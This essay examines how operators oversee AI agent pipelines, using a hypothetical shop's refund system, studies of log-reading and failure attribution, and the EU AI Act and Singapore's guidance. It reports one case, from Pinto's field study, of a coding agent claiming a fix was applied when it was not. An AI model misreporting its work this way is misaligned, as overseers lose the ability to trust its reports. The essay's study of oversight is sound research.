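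The code that creates the spans can also have gaps. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) explains that adding tracing to each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time. The project has been testing whether a team of agents can plan and write this code, with engineers reviewing both the plan and the result. If the plan omits an operation and the reviewers don't notice, the traces will look complete but never include a span for that operation.

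A trace records what a model wrote, whether or not it was true. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) describes a coding agent that reported a fix as done when the fix had never been applied to the code. The agent noticed this itself in a later turn. Until then, the false report looked like any other in the transcript, and only someone who opened the code file could have known it was false.

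### Examining runs on demand

Operators still have good reason to rely on traces. An operator doesn't need a complete mental model of the pipeline if she can examine any run when a question comes up. If Woods' theorem is right, her model gets less accurate as the pipeline grows, whereas a trace records what happened in a given run. Traces also remain available after the only person who understood the prompts leaves.

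But someone has to decide which run to open. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)*, for example, describes a tool that returns a trace when given the session's identifier. At the shop, the kettle refund looks like the other 2,000 requests that day. It took the usual time and produced no errors, and the customer has no reason to complain because they got the money. The person assigned to watch the refunds may not be able to open a trace, either. In Anthropic's console for Managed Agents, only developers and administrators can open the tracing view.

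The operator also has to know what to search for. A search for refunds on damage reported after thirty days would find the kettle refund, but she would run it only if she thought the pipeline might not be enforcing the limit. She needs to know only the shop's policy to think of this search, not how the pipeline works, and she could have it run every night. She would learn of the wrongly refused gift returns without a search, because those customers would complain. The errors most likely to stay hidden are those that favour the customer and break a rule nobody thought to check.

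CNCF's *The Signal in the Storm* (2025), an article based on a talk at an OpenTelemetry event, argues that teams collect more monitoring data than ever but still struggle during a failure to work out what broke, where and why. It adds that the extra data can give them an "illusion of control". The article is one practitioner's opinion about software in general. It doesn't justify keeping fewer traces of refunds, because the operator can ignore a trace she doesn't need but can't recover one she never stored.

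### Models that read the logs

A model can read far more traces than a person can, so an operator could have one read them all and report anything odd. Many of the methods that Wang and colleagues reviewed use models to organise or interpret logs. Some group hundreds of steps into a short outline, while others add information that was not in the log. The tool Watson, for example, has a model infer what an agent's reasoning might have been from its inputs and outputs. The guess can be useful, but an operator who reads "the drafter reasoned that the claim was in time" needs to know whether the drafter wrote that or a second model inferred it later.

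*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) tests a stricter method. It splits the agent's goal into separate requirements. For each one, a model looks for signs that the agent acted as if the requirement had been met, and for evidence of this in the agent's own words or its tools' output. Ordinary code then rejects any claim that doesn't point to a specific place in the trace. Human and AI judges both rated these explanations as more faithful and more complete than those from a model that was simply asked to explain the trace, which is the method an operator uses when pasting a trace into a chatbot.

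The stricter method could still approve the kettle refund. One requirement is that the customer reported the damage in time. The drafter acted as if they had, and the sixty-day passage supports this, so the explanation could correctly describe the decision as based on evidence from the trace. Vineis and colleagues don't intend their method to judge whether the agent's final answer is right. To catch the mistake, a reader has to know that the shop replaced the sixty-day rule.

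Pinto's field report describes using a model to diagnose faults from incomplete records. Pinto worked at a company whose software sends marketing messages, and used Claude Code to investigate eight database incidents over ten days. The agent could read all the code and search some of the live system's logs. It could not query the live database, so a person had to run its queries and return the results.

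Three of the incidents didn't depend on timing, and the agent diagnosed their causes correctly the first time. The other five occurred only when many processes used the database at once, and the agent's first diagnosis of each was wrong. One of these was a deadlock, in which two processes were each waiting for a record that the other had locked. The database had written a full report of which process was waiting for which, but the application's log included only the first part of it. The agent could see that a deadlock had happened but not what had caused it, so it made the software retry after a deadlock, and the retry introduced a new bug.

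Pinto concludes that access limited the agent more than reasoning did. The agent lacked some information about the live system in all five of these incidents and also made a reasoning error in four, a difference of only one incident. In the longest investigation, the agent ruled out six causes before it found the real one, a limit in a settings file that it could have read at any time. But only live measurements could have shown that the system was hitting this limit. In general, evidence from the live system, rather than further thought, corrected the agent's mistakes.

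Pinto directed the agent and classified its errors alone, which leaves room for bias. Most of the work also wasn't done by Claude. The company routed Claude Code through its own AI platform, where a cheaper DeepSeek model served about 79% of the calls and Claude Opus about 17%. A stronger model might have made fewer of the reasoning errors, but it could not have read the missing part of the deadlock report. (The session logs recorded which model answered each call. Anyone who went by the product's name would have been wrong about most of them.)

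### How an operator would notice a wrong summary

The agent's wrong diagnoses in Pinto's study were mostly consistent with everything it had seen. Such mistakes are hard to catch because a person who checks the diagnosis against the same logs will find that it fits. A second model reading the same shortened log would have been little help for the same reason. According to Pinto, the team caught the mistakes only because a person knew enough about databases to doubt the explanation, ask for the right evidence and check whether the fix had worked. The model still saved that person work.

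Suppose a model reads the kettle trace and correctly reports that the drafter applied an outdated sixty-day rule from an old file. The operator can now explain this refund, but she has learned little else about the pipeline. If she had opened the file herself, she might have noticed the rule on gifts a few lines further down, which the model left out because she had asked only about the kettle. Without knowing about that rule, she is as likely as before to delete the file and break gift returns.

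Pointers to the trace, like those that Vineis and colleagues require, let an operator easily catch an invented claim by opening the span. To find what a summary left out, she has to read some traces in full. If a model wrongly summarises 1% of runs and she checks 50 runs at random each day, she has a 39% chance of picking at least one bad summary on the first day and a 92% chance within five days, though she still has to recognise the error.

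Pinto also recommends that agents write down each suspected cause and the evidence that ruled it out. The team already kept such a list, mainly so that new sessions wouldn't repeat old mistakes. The list would also let an operator see that a confident diagnosis was the agent's seventh, and why the first six were wrong.

She can also test the summaries by planting faults. For example, she could put an outdated rule in a copy of the policy files, run twenty cases with the payment tool disconnected, and count how many of the model's summaries mention the rule. If only twelve do, she knows roughly how often the model misses this kind of fault. She would need a different test for a missing span, because the model can't read what the tool never recorded.

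## Experiments in which people look for the fault in an agent's log

A few small experiments have tested how well people can diagnose an agent's failure, usually by giving them the log of the failed run and asking what went wrong. People who have only the raw log often can't tell. Better displays and written explanations seem to help, although most of the researchers were testing tools they had built themselves. When other researchers asked experts to name the one step that caused each failure, the experts often disagreed, partly because some failures don't have a single cause.

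### How long a log takes to read

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) cites a study of software agents whose average run contained between 23,000 and 1.2 million tokens, depending on the agent. If a token is three-quarters of an English word and a person reads 250 words a minute, the shorter run takes about 70 minutes to read and the longer one 60 hours. These estimates assume ordinary prose, and most people read the code and file paths that fill logs more slowly.

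Much of the text is repetition, however, because many agents send their whole history with every request. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, ran a coding agent on 20 programming tasks. It took in an average of 1.46 million tokens per task, but about 98% of them were repeats read from the cache. Only about 28,000 input tokens were new, and the model wrote about 18,000 more. A person would need more than two hours to read both once, while the agent finished in about four and a half minutes.

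The kettle refund used only about 6,800 tokens, so the shop's operator could read everything in its trace in twenty minutes.

### Twelve people with a raw log or a debugger

AgentStepper is a debugger for software agents. It displays a run as two conversations side by side, one between the agent's code and the model, and the other between the code and the tools. A model summarises each message in a sentence, and another panel shows how the files changed after each tool call. Developers can also pause a live run and edit a prompt or a tool's output before continuing.

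Hutter and Pradel recruited twelve computer science students, half of them PhD candidates. Four knew nothing about language-model agents beforehand. Six used AgentStepper, and the other six searched the raw logs in an ordinary code editor. Everyone examined finished runs, so the experiment tested AgentStepper's display but not its pausing and editing features.

One task tested whether people could follow a run. An agent had tried to add income tracking to a personal finance program but got stuck repeating the same edit. Participants had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions, such as which software packages the agent had installed and how its last four changes were related. The median score was 64% with the raw logs and 67% with the debugger.

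In the other two tasks, participants had 12 minutes to find a bug in the agent's own code that had made the run fail. One agent was repairing a Java library, but its changes never reached the files, even though the tool reported success. The other could not connect to the container it was supposed to work in. Each bug was found by one of six participants using raw logs and three of five using the debugger. Hutter and Pradel had excluded one debugger user who already knew both agents.

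Hutter and Pradel report that the difference was statistically significant for both bugs, but the groups look too small to support that. Suppose four of the eleven people would have found a given bug with either tool. Chance alone would still put three or more of those four in the debugger group about 20% of the time. For the two bugs combined, the probability falls to about 5%, but this calculation treats two attempts by the same person as independent.

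The debugger probably did help with the Java bug, because it showed that no file had changed. This was very hard to tell from the log, which contained a message reporting a successful change. Participants also found the debugger less frustrating, rating their frustration at 2.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.4 for the raw logs.

At the speed assumed above, a person can read about 4,000 tokens in twelve minutes. If the runs were as long as the shortest average that Hutter and Pradel cite, participants could have read about a sixth of the log, and would have had to choose which parts to read before they knew what was wrong.

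### Why following a run is different from finding its fault

The debugger raised scores by 3 percentage points on the comprehension questions and 43 points on the bug-finding tasks. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, since participants could earn partial credit for their answers about the run but not for partly identifying a bug. The tasks also involved different agents. Still, there are good reasons to expect that someone can be good at one of these skills and not the other.

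People could answer many of the comprehension questions by copying the right passage from the log, which the rules allowed. For example, if the agent installed a package, the log contains the command. But no line in the log of the Java repair showed that a change had failed to reach a file. To find that bug, a person has to suspect that the success message is false, work out what else would be true if it were, and look for that. The operators at Three Mile Island had a similar problem with their indicator light.

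Similarly, an operator could describe every step of the kettle refund and still miss the fault, which they could find only by comparing the refund with the current policy. A shop that tested its overseers by asking them to describe a run would learn little about whether they could spot a wrong refund.

People can also find a fault without fully understanding it. For example, a clerk who finds the kettle refund by searching for late claims may know enough to stop the payments but not to fix the pipeline.

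### Explanations written by a model

An operator who can't find the fault can ask a model to explain the log. In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, Joshi (2026) tested this with ten software developers and ten people in jobs such as product management and design. Each person saw three failures of a coding agent: one as a raw trace, one with an added explanation from a chatbot of the person's choice, and one with a report from Joshi's tool. The report contained a diagram of the run, a written explanation of the cause and recommended fixes.

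| Measure | Raw trace | With a chatbot's explanation | With Joshi's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers who named the root cause | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Developers' average time | 8.4 minutes | 5.2 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| Non-developers who named the root cause | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Non-developers' average time | 12.8 minutes | 7.1 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| Non-developers' confidence, out of 7 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

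If these figures are reliable, people without an engineering background who are given a good explanation do better than developers who are given a raw trace. That would be good news for companies whose overseers are clerks or nurses.

The study has serious weaknesses, though. Joshi built the tool and is the study's only author. Each person saw only one failure in each condition, so a few unusually clear failures could have changed the results. Two experts rated the fixes that people proposed, but Joshi doesn't explain who judged the root causes or how. The paper's text also describes 43.8% of the agent's failures as planning failures, while the table lists one in 32. This error should make readers cautious about the paper's other numbers.

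The failures were also easy for the tool to explain. In 18 of the 32 failures that Joshi collected, the agent ran out of steps, and in some runs Joshi had allowed it only one or two. The tool had access to this limit when it generated its report. Since the report stated the cause, people could score well by repeating it.

Operators most need to know how people react when the explanation is wrong. Joshi's tool classified 26 of the 32 failures correctly, so some of its reports would probably have misled their readers, but Joshi gives no separate results for those. Pinto's team caught such mistakes only because someone knew enough about databases to doubt them, and Joshi's non-developers would have had little basis for doubt. With a chatbot's explanation, these non-developers named the right cause only about half the time, yet they were twice as confident as with the raw trace.

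### Pictures of the run

Yan and colleagues' tool, VibeTrace, draws an agent's run as a flowchart and marks failed actions in red. To test it, they took excerpts from ten real coding sessions and wrote one multiple-choice question about each, asking what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Twenty people who had used coding agents answered all ten questions, five with the flowchart and five with the text log. They got 95% right with the flowchart and 76% with the log, and took 44 seconds per question with the flowchart instead of 100.

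Even the score for the text log is much higher than any score people achieved with raw logs in the other two experiments. The participants and tasks were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Yan and colleagues had also cut each log down to an excerpt and listed the possible answers. People may be fairly good at recognising a fault once someone has narrowed the search, but much worse at finding one in a whole log.

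A flowchart can only help people find the failures it displays. In a later session, one user had asked an agent to compare two ways of building a chat interface and put the results on a web page. VibeTrace marked three actions in red. One failed because a search service briefly refused requests, which was harmless because later searches worked. The other two failed because the agent had no tool for writing files, so the web page never appeared. The user had to work out which errors mattered. In the shop example, the kettle run would have no actions marked in red.

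This user looked for the cause in the agent's own closing summary, which was correct. In earlier interviews by Yan and colleagues, however, 12 experienced users of coding agents questioned whether the agents' accounts of their own work were reliable and preferred to see the agents' actions directly.

*XAGEN* (Wang, Koh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews that illustrate the difficulty of finding faults when several agents share a job. The 12 interviewees, mostly developers, worked at the same company as some of the researchers. One sometimes waited ten minutes for a run to finish before seeing whether a fix had worked. Another complained that when something is wrong, agents "will basically keep doing it". A third, who had three agents working in a loop, wanted to know which deserved credit for a result and said nobody knew how to decide.

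Wang and colleagues then built XAgen, which draws the workflow as a flowchart and has a model grade each task. Eight people tried it on two workflows that the researchers had deliberately set up badly, and rated it above a combination of raw logs and a commercial dashboard. Several said the model's grades helped them see which agent was responsible. But the researchers collected only opinions and didn't measure whether people found more faults or fixed them correctly. Participants sometimes pasted the model's comments straight into the agents' prompts, which adds a new fault to the workflow if the comment is wrong.

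### Naming the step that caused the failure

Failure attribution means identifying which part of a pipeline caused a failed run, and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a definition that most later work uses, along with Who&When, a set of labelled failures.

A mistaken action in a failed run is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one makes the run succeed. The actions before it stay the same, and the later ones are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause of the failure.

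Let *τ* be the run and *τ*₍ₜ₎ the same run after a correction at step *t*. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The cause is the earliest step *t* for which *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*₍ₜ₎) = 0.

*StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defends choosing the earliest error on the grounds that one mistake often sets off others and that a single origin is the simplest explanation. This is sensible for many failures. It makes sense, for example, to blame the sorter when its wrong label misleads every later part of the refund pipeline.

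Who&When contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems working on questions that often required web searches. Three experts spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, labelling the agent and step responsible for each. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, depending on the expert, and settled those by discussion. They worked from the logs, so they had to judge what a correction would have changed.

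### Two wrong refunds

Suppose a customer returns a lamp that cost £45, plus £5 for gift wrapping. The shop's policy doesn't allow refunds for wrapping, and both the drafter and the checker receive that part of the policy. The drafter proposes £50 anyway, the checker approves it, and the shop pays £5 too much. Correcting either the draft or the approval would have prevented the overpayment, so both mistakes are decisive errors. The definition selects the draft because it came first.

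That answer is reasonable but may not be the most useful. If the checker has been approving all kinds of bad drafts, the operator could prevent more errors by fixing the checker than by adding a line about wrapping to the drafter's prompt.

Suppose another customer returns a lamp and a vase. The drafter looks up the price of a larger lamp, £60 instead of £45. It then uses the vase's price before a discount, £25 instead of £20. The shop refunds £85 when it should have refunded £65. The checker never receives the order record, so it could not have caught either mistake. Correcting only the lamp's price would reduce the refund to £70, and correcting only the vase's price would reduce it to £80, so no single correction would have produced the right refund.

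If a correction changes only one action, this run has no decisive error. But under Zhang and colleagues' definition, a correction also makes the later actions correct. Correcting the lamp's price therefore corrects the vase's price too, because the drafter looked up the vase later, so the lamp lookup is the decisive error. If the drafter had looked up the vase first, the vase lookup would have been the decisive error, although the shop would have overpaid by the same amount.

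*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different definition, in which the system runs again from the corrected step and may make new mistakes or repeat old ones.

| Correction | Result if all later steps become correct | Result if the pipeline runs again from that step |
|---|---|---|
| Gift wrapping: the draft | Right refund | Right refund, barring a new mistake |
| Gift wrapping: the approval | Right refund | Right refund if the drafter revises the amount properly |
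| Two prices: the lamp | Right refund | Right refund only if the drafter gets the vase right this time |
| Two prices: the vase | £15 too much | £15 too much |

If the drafter takes the wrong price for the vase in 60% of runs, correcting the lamp's price will produce the right refund in the other 40%. Whether the lamp lookup counts as decisive then depends on which rerun the operator looks at. She could avoid this by running the case many times and reporting how often each correction works, but she would then have a percentage for each correction instead of a single cause.

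### Whether a failure has one cause

Some evidence from agents supports Cook's view that accidents have no single root cause. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, report that 81% of the 143 agent traces in one collection contain more than one labelled error, with an average of about four per trace. But several errors can have one origin, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

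They also replayed 596 failed customer-service runs by a small model, checking at each step whether the right actions could still have produced the right result. Only 66 runs (11%) included an action that made the right result impossible. In the other runs, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a person while the task was still possible.

These runs show that a run can fail without any one action ruining it, which is a different problem from faults combining, as they did with the lamp and the vase. The share was 2% for the same model's retail tasks but 87% for a set of telecom tasks by the stronger GPT-4.1.

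When no action ruined the run, researchers have to choose by convention which step to blame. Naagarajan and Streif chose the point where the agent gave up. They used a model to label the decisive step in 34 failed airline runs, and its labels matched theirs 41% of the time. When they gave it the convention, the match rose to 85%. Most of its apparent errors had come from using a different definition of the cause.

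People disagree too, even when they have the same written rules. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 22 graduate students in computer science label failed runs that averaged 156 steps. When two students independently labelled the same run, they agreed 66% of the time on which part of the system was responsible. They picked the same step 40% of the time, and in 38% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart.

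Models agree somewhat more often, though the runs were shorter. To label training data for ReCast, Jin and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to name the cause of failure in each of 1,496 failed runs, which averaged 26 steps. The models that gave usable answers were unanimous on 766 runs (51%), and two of the three agreed on another 346. The remaining 384, about a quarter, went to people for review.

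Many of these failures must have had a step that stood out, because three judges guessing at random among 26 steps would all agree less than once in 600 runs. That step may still not have been the cause, since the judges could all have made the same mistake. When judges disagree, the failure may have had several causes, or a judge may have misread the log. But skilled readers often choose steps more than 20 apart, and carelessness is unlikely to fully explain such large gaps.

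Some newer collections therefore record more than one answer. Zhang, Feng and colleagues describe one, *Failure as a Process*, that marks three points in a run: the decisive error, the point after which the run could not recover, and the first visible sign of trouble. If the shop's sorter mislabelled a complaint, these might be the wrong label, the payment, and a draft reply that answered the wrong complaint. Another is a benchmark by In and colleagues that covers failures from multiple perspectives. Naagarajan and Streif cite it among studies that describe asking for a single faulty step as often ill-posed.

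For each wrong refund, the shop's operator can list the corrections that might have prevented it, alone or together, and rerun the case with each, instead of looking for a single answer. She would find that the gift-wrapping error has two remedies and that the lamp and vase need both prices corrected. This takes more work than accepting one named step, but she learns what to change.

### How well models find the step

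An automatic method would save much of the labour that went into Who&When. In 2025, Zhang, Yin and colleagues' best scores were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. Those figures are now out of date, and the table gives the best exact-step scores from two 2026 papers.

| Set of failures | How the errors arose | Length of runs | Best exact-step score |
|---|---|---|---|
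| Who&When, automatically designed teams | In ordinary runs | At most 10 steps | 45% |
| Who&When, hand-designed team | In ordinary runs | 5 to 130 steps | 33% |
| AFTraj-2K | Some planted, some in ordinary runs | About 12 turns on average | 84% |
| Who&When Pro, text tasks | Planted by researchers | About 6 steps on average | 91% |
| LongRCA Bench | In ordinary runs | About 156 steps on average | 24% |

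The first four scores are for ReCast, which learns which patterns in a language model's internal activity tend to mark the faulty step as the model processes a log. Its two highest scores come from sets that Jin and colleagues also used to train it, although the training and test runs were different. Those sets also contain errors that researchers planted, which may be easier to recognise than errors that arise naturally. An operator whose agents fail on long runs, in ways specific to those agents, should expect results closer to the bottom row.

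That row is for a method that Zhang, Feng and colleagues designed for long logs. It first picks out suspicious steps, then checks whether earlier instructions already contained the error. They ran it on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive model, and a stronger model might do better. The method also named the responsible part of the system 51% of the time. A rule that always named the part most often at fault in each set of tasks would have been right 40% of the time.

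If a second trained person picks the same step only 40% of the time, a method that matches the final label 24% of the time isn't as far behind people as it sounds. Experts had settled disagreements about the labels and removed runs that remained ambiguous, so the labels are better than one person's first attempt. But some of the method's "wrong" answers may be other steps where a correction would also have saved the run.

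A method can also be useful when its first choice is wrong. On one set of 85 failures, ReCast's first choice was the labelled step 36% of the time, but its top five included that step 78% of the time. An operator could check five steps in a few minutes. She would still need to recognise the fault, but people seem to find that easier than searching the whole log.

Unreliable diagnoses can also be informative when there are many of them. Zhang, Yin and colleagues found that their three methods usually picked the wrong step, but all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one in the hand-designed team that made decisive errors most often. An operator with hundreds of failures could learn which agent needs work, even if she couldn't trust the diagnosis of any one run.

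### Who took part and what they already knew

None of these studies measured how well operators find faults in their own live systems. The participants in AgentStepper's experiment had not written the agents, and Joshi's participants looked at failures that Joshi had collected. Some of the eight expert users who tried VibeTrace later used it for their own projects. Yan and colleagues recorded how they used it and what they thought of it, but not whether their diagnoses were correct.

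Operators might do better than these participants because they know what their pipeline is for, can rerun a case, and usually have more than 12 minutes. The shop's operator would probably know its current refund policy, which a student recruited for an experiment would not.

But participants also had the advantage of knowing that something had gone wrong. In both bug tasks, they even knew that the fault was in the agent's code. An operator often has to find the failed run before looking for the cause.

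Automatic monitors don't yet make that easy. Naagarajan and Streif built one that reads the model's internal activity, which an operator who rents a model usually can't do. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10% of successful runs. If 1% of the shop's 2,000 daily refunds were wrong, a monitor with the same accuracy would raise about 210 alerts a day. About 13 of those would be for wrong refunds, and the monitor would miss the other seven. Reading a day's flagged traces would take about 70 hours at twenty minutes each.

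Familiarity with a system may not always help, either. The Java repair agent failed because a tool reported success when nothing had changed. The person who wrote that tool might find the fault quickly because they know how the tool works, or they might be slower than a stranger to doubt its message. An experiment could test this by planting the same fault in a copy of a pipeline and giving the log to both the person who built the pipeline and an operator who inherited it.

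## The European rule that overseers must understand the system

The European Union's AI Act relies on people to notice when certain AI systems go wrong, although people often fail to find the fault in an agent's log. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that an overseer can understand what the systems can and can't do. Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to assign competent people to oversee them. Neither article will apply before December 2027.

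### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* explains, a provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. For an agent pipeline, the provider is usually the builder and the deployer is the operator.

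The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things an overseer must be able to do. The examples below assume the Act covers the refund pipeline.

| The overseer must be able to | Example at the shop |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that the checker never receives the customer's message, and notices when more late claims succeed |
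| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | She doesn't assume a draft is right because the last 200 were |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that the checker's approval means the draft matches the policy passages, which may be out of date |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She refuses a refund that the checker approved |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She halts payments without leaving refunds half finished |

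An overseer can know a system's "capacities and limitations" without knowing how it works, just as a driver can know that a car brakes badly in the rain without knowing why. Of the four tests of understanding, prediction comes closest to this requirement, because someone who knows a system's limits can say roughly where it will fail. Interpreting an output correctly takes some ability to explain it. Nothing on the list requires an overseer to know everything the pipeline contains or to reconstruct a particular run.

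Providers also only have to enable this understanding as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". A provider that wrote a clear guide might have done enough even if the overseer never opened it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and support them. It must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system could present a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. But neither article requires anyone to test whether the overseer can spot a wrong decision.

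The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

### Which systems the rule covers, and when

Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first, defined in the Act's Annex III, covers fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The second is AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates. A pipeline that screens job applications would probably be high-risk, but one that handles refunds for kettles almost certainly wouldn't be.

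The high-risk rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but amendments postponing them took effect six days earlier, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), says the rules were delayed mainly because technical standards and the national authorities that will enforce the rules were not ready on time.

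A system already on the market or in use when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Companies may therefore argue about what counts as a significant change to an agent pipeline. A new model or a rewritten prompt can change many decisions, but a company that wanted to keep its exemption would have an incentive to call either routine maintenance.

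The amendments also weakened a duty that does apply to an ordinary refund pipeline. Companies that provide or use any kind of AI previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about it, but now they only have to take measures to help staff gain that knowledge.

### Who would know what about the refund pipeline

Suppose the Act covered refunds, and a software firm assembled the shop's pipeline from two developers' models, a rented search service and a bank's payment tool. The software firm would be the provider and the shop would be the deployer.

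| Who | What they know | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | The models' training, known weaknesses and planned changes | That the models decide refunds |
| Search service | How it ranks passages | That two of the shop's policy files conflict |
| Software firm | The prompts, the tools and how the parts connect | Which policy is current, or that a developer has changed a default setting |
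| Shop | Its current policy and what customers complain about | That the checker never receives the customer's message |

The Act requires some of this information to be shared. Article 25, as given on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, requires the software firm and each supplier to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide so that the firm can meet its duties. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaking this rule. The shop, in turn, must tell the software firm about serious incidents. It must also make sure that any input data it controls is relevant to the system's purpose, so it would arguably be responsible for the outdated sixty-day rule.

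These rules work less well for companies that the software firm doesn't deal with directly. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) points out that a provider can't make an agreement with a supplier it can't identify. The supplier may also not know that a high-risk system uses its service. Both problems can arise when an agent calls an outside web service while it is running.

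Schnurr suggests passing requests along the chain, so that the search service would collect what the software firm needs from its own suppliers. He would limit the Article 25 duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider about the high-risk system, and let others rule out high-risk uses in their terms. This would be much easier to carry out than separate agreements with everyone. But a company two steps away would owe the software firm nothing under the Act, and Schnurr leaves it to future guidance to settle how far its duties to its own customer should go. (The think tank that published his paper received support or input for the series from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Schnurr writes in a personal capacity.)

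Suppliers of free and open-source tools don't need to sign an agreement unless they supply a general-purpose model. If the software firm built on free tools whose documentation didn't explain how to combine them, as with LangGraph and Docker, nobody would have to give it the missing explanation.

The shop may also lack records. It must keep the pipeline's logs for at least six months, but only the logs it controls. If the software firm keeps the logs on its own servers, Article 26 doesn't entitle the shop to see them. The overseer could then have every ability listed in Article 14 and still be unable to work out how the kettle refund happened.

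If the shop put its own name on the pipeline or modified it substantially, it would become the provider. The software firm would then have to give the shop technical documentation, tell it about known failure modes and let it test the system. The shop would have a right to more information after changing the pipeline than before, when that information could have helped it decide what to change.

Even if every supplier met its duties, each would describe only its own part. Schnurr notes that agents working together may behave in ways that their individual models don't. The law makes the software firm responsible for the whole system, but no supplier can tell the firm how that system will behave, so the firm has to find out by testing.

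### Singapore's advice on agents

IMDA wrote Singapore's framework, first published in January 2026, specifically for agents. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a best-practice guide, and it has no legal force. It puts more emphasis than Article 14 on limiting what an agent can do, and IMDA accepts that people can't continuously watch every agent at scale.

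IMDA recommends asking for a person's approval at significant points, such as before an agent takes a high-stakes, irreversible or unusual action. It counts payments as irreversible, but also describes an arrangement in which only payments above a set amount need approval. The shop would need a similar threshold, because one clerk approving all 2,000 refunds in an eight-hour day would have about 14 seconds for each. She would have nearly five minutes for each if only the 100 largest needed approval.

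IMDA advises that approval requests be short and clear, and that they explain the risk instead of presenting long logs. This is sensible because people do poorly with raw logs. A short request for the kettle refund might include the statement that the customer reported the damage within the sixty-day limit. A clerk would have no reason to object unless they knew that the limit was now thirty days, in which case they would reject the request at once without understanding anything about the pipeline.

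IMDA also deals with missing records more directly than Article 26. It tells organisations to ask vendors for features such as logs of tool calls, and to consider another product or a narrower use if a vendor can't provide them. This advice is most useful before the shop signs a contract, when it can still choose another vendor.

### What overseers need

Long before language models existed, researchers doubted that people could supervise automatic systems well. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the tasks that designers couldn't automate, while taking away the practice they need to do them. People usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than before. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even motivated people can't stay effectively attentive for more than about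 half an hour if very little happens.

She also observed that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors wouldn't have those skills. The shop faces the same problem. Clerks who used to decide refunds know the policy well, but a clerk hired after the shop started using the pipeline may never have decided a refund.

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found little evidence that people can do what the policies ask. People often accept a system's bad advice and override its good advice. Green argues that these policies can make a flawed system seem acceptable and shift the blame for its mistakes to the person overseeing it. He would require agencies to show that their proposed oversight works before they use an algorithm.

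Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, consider the evidence more mixed, because operators have caught automated errors in some studies and training can help. They propose that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions and attention, and the intention to reduce risk.

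The shop's overseer could fail to meet any of these conditions. The pipeline paid for the kettle within 14 seconds of the request, so unless it holds payments, she has no power to stop them. If her screen shows only the amount and the customer's name, she doesn't know enough. After several hours of similar cases, her attention will drift. And if her manager judges her by how quickly customers get their money, she has a reason to approve everything.

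Sterz and colleagues accept that an overseer may be ignorant of some aspects of the situation as long as she knows enough to achieve her goals, which includes knowing that a risk exists and what would reduce it. How much she needs to know depends on the job. They also argue that a person who lacks the power, knowledge or self-control to prevent an outcome isn't morally responsible for it. By that standard, the shop couldn't fairly blame a clerk for the kettle refund if it had never told her which policy was current.

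Employers can also influence overseers' motivation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on research on job design to suggest that satisfying work could make overseers more likely to have the right intentions.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven think people can control a system without watching every decision it makes. Their 2018 account of meaningful human control, which they developed with autonomous weapons and self-driving cars in mind, has two conditions. The system has to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of the situation. At least one person involved in designing or using it must also be able to understand what it can do, and to appreciate that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

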